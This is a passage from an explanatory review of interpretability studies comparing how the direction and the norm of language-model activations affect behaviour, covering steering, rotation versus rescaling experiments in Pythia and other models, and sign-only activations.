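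The benefit falls well short of restoring fluency, since perplexity at this setting is still 84 times normal. Perplexity on Wikipedia passages is also only an indirect measure of how fluent the steered model's own text is. The gain in the target behaviour varied by at most 2.5 points across multipliers, but the gains were small, and at a cosine of 0.7 the gain doubled between β = 0.9 and β = 1.2. These results therefore don't establish that length has no influence on the concept's effect.

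Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept. This is hard to reconcile with normalization, which cancels β before the next block receives the activation. The ratio of the concept to everything else in the activation is also the same for every β. More likely, the outputs of later blocks change a longer activation's direction less, so their responses to an unnatural input do less damage.

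Preserving the norm had little effect by itself. Ordinary addition gave much the same results with and without rescaling, but fixed rotation, which also preserves the norm, raised perplexity far more at strong settings. This may be because of the first token of the text, which has a very large norm in many models and which many attention heads rely on. Adding a vector of fixed length barely changes that token's direction, whereas a fixed rotation turns it as much as any other token.

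Rotating an activation can harm a model even when the activation extends just as far along the concept's direction. In another test, they held both the norm and the concept's cosine fixed and rotated the remaining part of the activation, u, by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Perplexity rose by a further 22 to 23 percent.

### Rotating and rescaling by equal distances

To compare the importance of angle and norm in general, researchers have to decide how large a rotation is equivalent to a given change in length. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, made both changes move the activation the same distance, δ. For an activation of norm r, they multiplied it by 1 + δ/r or 1 − δ/r, chosen at random, or turned it in a random direction by the angle

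θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2r²)).

For example, if an activation has a norm of 20 and δ is 5, rescaling changes the norm to 15 or 25, and rotation turns the activation by 14 degrees.

They made these changes at every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, and measured the loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences and the accuracy of subject–verb agreement on 200 pairs of sentences. In each pair, the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability, such as "The dogs run" over "The dogs runs". Without any changes, the loss was 4.107 and the agreement accuracy was 89.5 percent.

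| Distance δ | Added loss, rescaled | Added loss, rotated | Agreement points lost, rescaled | Agreement points lost, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 20.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 33.5 | 12.4 |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 36.0 | 22.1 |

At the smallest distance, rotation harmed prediction 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. The ratio fell to 1.4 at a distance of 20, where both changes had badly damaged the model. But rescaling harmed agreement much more than rotation did.

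Normalization accounts for much of the difference in loss, because it cancels a rescaling of the activation before the next block uses it but doesn't cancel a rotation.

The agreement result is more puzzling. A rotation of size 5 multiplied the model's perplexity by about 43 but lowered its agreement accuracy by only 1.6 points. The agreement test compares two nearly identical sentences, so general damage may cancel out. The random choice between lengthening and shortening could instead add a difference between the two sentences. If it lengthened the activations for one and shortened them for the other, their probabilities would differ for reasons unrelated to grammar.

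Vardhan and Teja propose that the norm encodes a word's depth in the syntax tree. But the correlation between the two was 0.142, so depth accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in norm, which seems too little to explain a loss of 20 points. The norm contained some grammatical information. A probe given only the norm identified a word's part of speech 29.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing and 81.6 percent for a probe given activations scaled to length one.

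They also traced how the damage spreads by inserting stored outputs from an undisturbed run. Restoring the attention outputs removed 28.4 percent of the loss caused by rotation and 15.2 percent of the loss caused by rescaling. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs removed 13.7 percent of the loss from rotation and 29.9 percent of the loss from rescaling. Angle therefore seems to matter more for attention in this model, although most of the damage from either change remained after each repair.

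### How far the Pythia result extends

Rotation and rescaling moved activations equally far only at the point where Vardhan and Teja made each change. They repeated the changes over eight layers and the model amplified them, so by layer 15, with δ = 5, rotated activations were 35.9 from their normal positions, compared with 12.7 for rescaled ones. Some of the difference in harm comes from this growth. Changing all tokens in eight layers is also weak evidence about the effect of changing one token in one layer.

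Random rotations are a poor test of any particular concept. An activation in Pythia-410M has 1,024 entries, so a random displacement of length 5 typically has a component of only 5/√1024, or 0.16, along a given concept's direction. The experiment therefore mostly measures the harm from slightly disturbing everything the activation encodes. A rotation towards or away from a known concept could have a very different effect.

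The models were also small. Pythia-1.4B showed the same pattern, with a ratio of 56.8 at a distance of 2, compared with 23.2 in the smaller model. Vardhan and Teja suggest that angle may matter more in larger models. But the ratio is highest for small changes, so it could also be higher in the larger model if that model's activations are longer, which would make the same distance a smaller relative change. OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, had a similar ratio of 32.7, although restoring attention in that model helped more after rescaling than after rotation.

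TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, showed the opposite pattern for prediction, with rescaling about five times as harmful as rotation at small distances. Vardhan and Teja attribute this to the type of normalization. That explanation is doubtful because RMSNorm cancels a positive multiplier just as LayerNorm does, and one model isn't enough to separate the effect of normalization from other differences. Activation size could also explain the result. Llama models often have shorter activations than Pythia models, and if δ is larger than the norm, "shortening" an activation reverses its direction.

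### Scaled copies of a reasoning state

A more targeted experiment made a single change to one activation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to directly answer questions from 25 reasoning tasks. They also had each model write out its reasoning, then inserted activations from that text, one at a time, into the run where the model answered directly. For each question, they averaged the activations that produced the correct answer and subtracted half the average of those that didn't to get a target vector.

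They then changed the activation at the last token of the direct prompt. In one set of runs, they rotated it towards the target without changing its length. In the other, they replaced it with the target scaled to different lengths, given here relative to the average of the successful activations.

| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% correct | 52% correct |
| Rotated a quarter of the way | 54% | 56% |
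| Rotated halfway | 71% | 67% |
| Rotated all the way | 85% | 86% |
| Replaced, 0.25 times the length | 70% | 60% |
| Replaced, 0.5 times | 83% | 83% |
| Replaced, 1 times | 85% | 87% |
| Replaced, 4 times | 84% | 86% |

The researchers used the correct answers to build the targets, so the high accuracies don't measure reasoning ability. The comparison between angle and length is still informative. Rotating further towards the target raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points, while an eightfold change in length, from 0.5 to 4 times, changed it by at most 4 points.

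Length may have mattered so little partly because the change came late, when only a few blocks were left to add their outputs. The drop at a quarter of the length fits this explanation, since those outputs change the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one. The target differs from question to question, so the rise in accuracy with rotation doesn't show that the models represent degrees of a single concept.

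### Signs and sizes of single entries

"Magnitude" can also refer to the size of each entry in the activation vector, regardless of its sign. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) replaced every entry of the final activation with 1 or −1, according to its sign, and had the model predict the next token. Across four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, this preserved 56 to 94 percent of top-5 accuracy, while shuffling the signs among the entries reduced it to zero. Using only the 800 largest entries worked at least as well as using all of them.

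Signs also carried much of the information in early layers. Nalagatla and colleagues corrupted the activation for the subject of a prompt, then restored the original signs but kept the corrupted sizes. Across eight models, this recovered a median of 94 to 100 percent of the answer's lost probability. They conclude that signs encode content and sizes encode strength or confidence.

However, replacing each entry with its sign preserves much of the activation's direction. If the entries are normally distributed around zero, the cosine between the activation and its signs is about 0.80. The result therefore shows that models can tolerate a large, structured error in direction. It doesn't test whether the entries' sizes encode confidence, because top-5 accuracy depends on which tokens rank highest, not on their probabilities.

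It also doesn't show that a concept is only present or absent. A concept's direction usually has nonzero weights on many entries, and the projection adds up their contributions. If 100 entries have equal weights and each entry of the vector is 1 or −1, the projection can take 101 different values, enough to represent a temperature in small steps.
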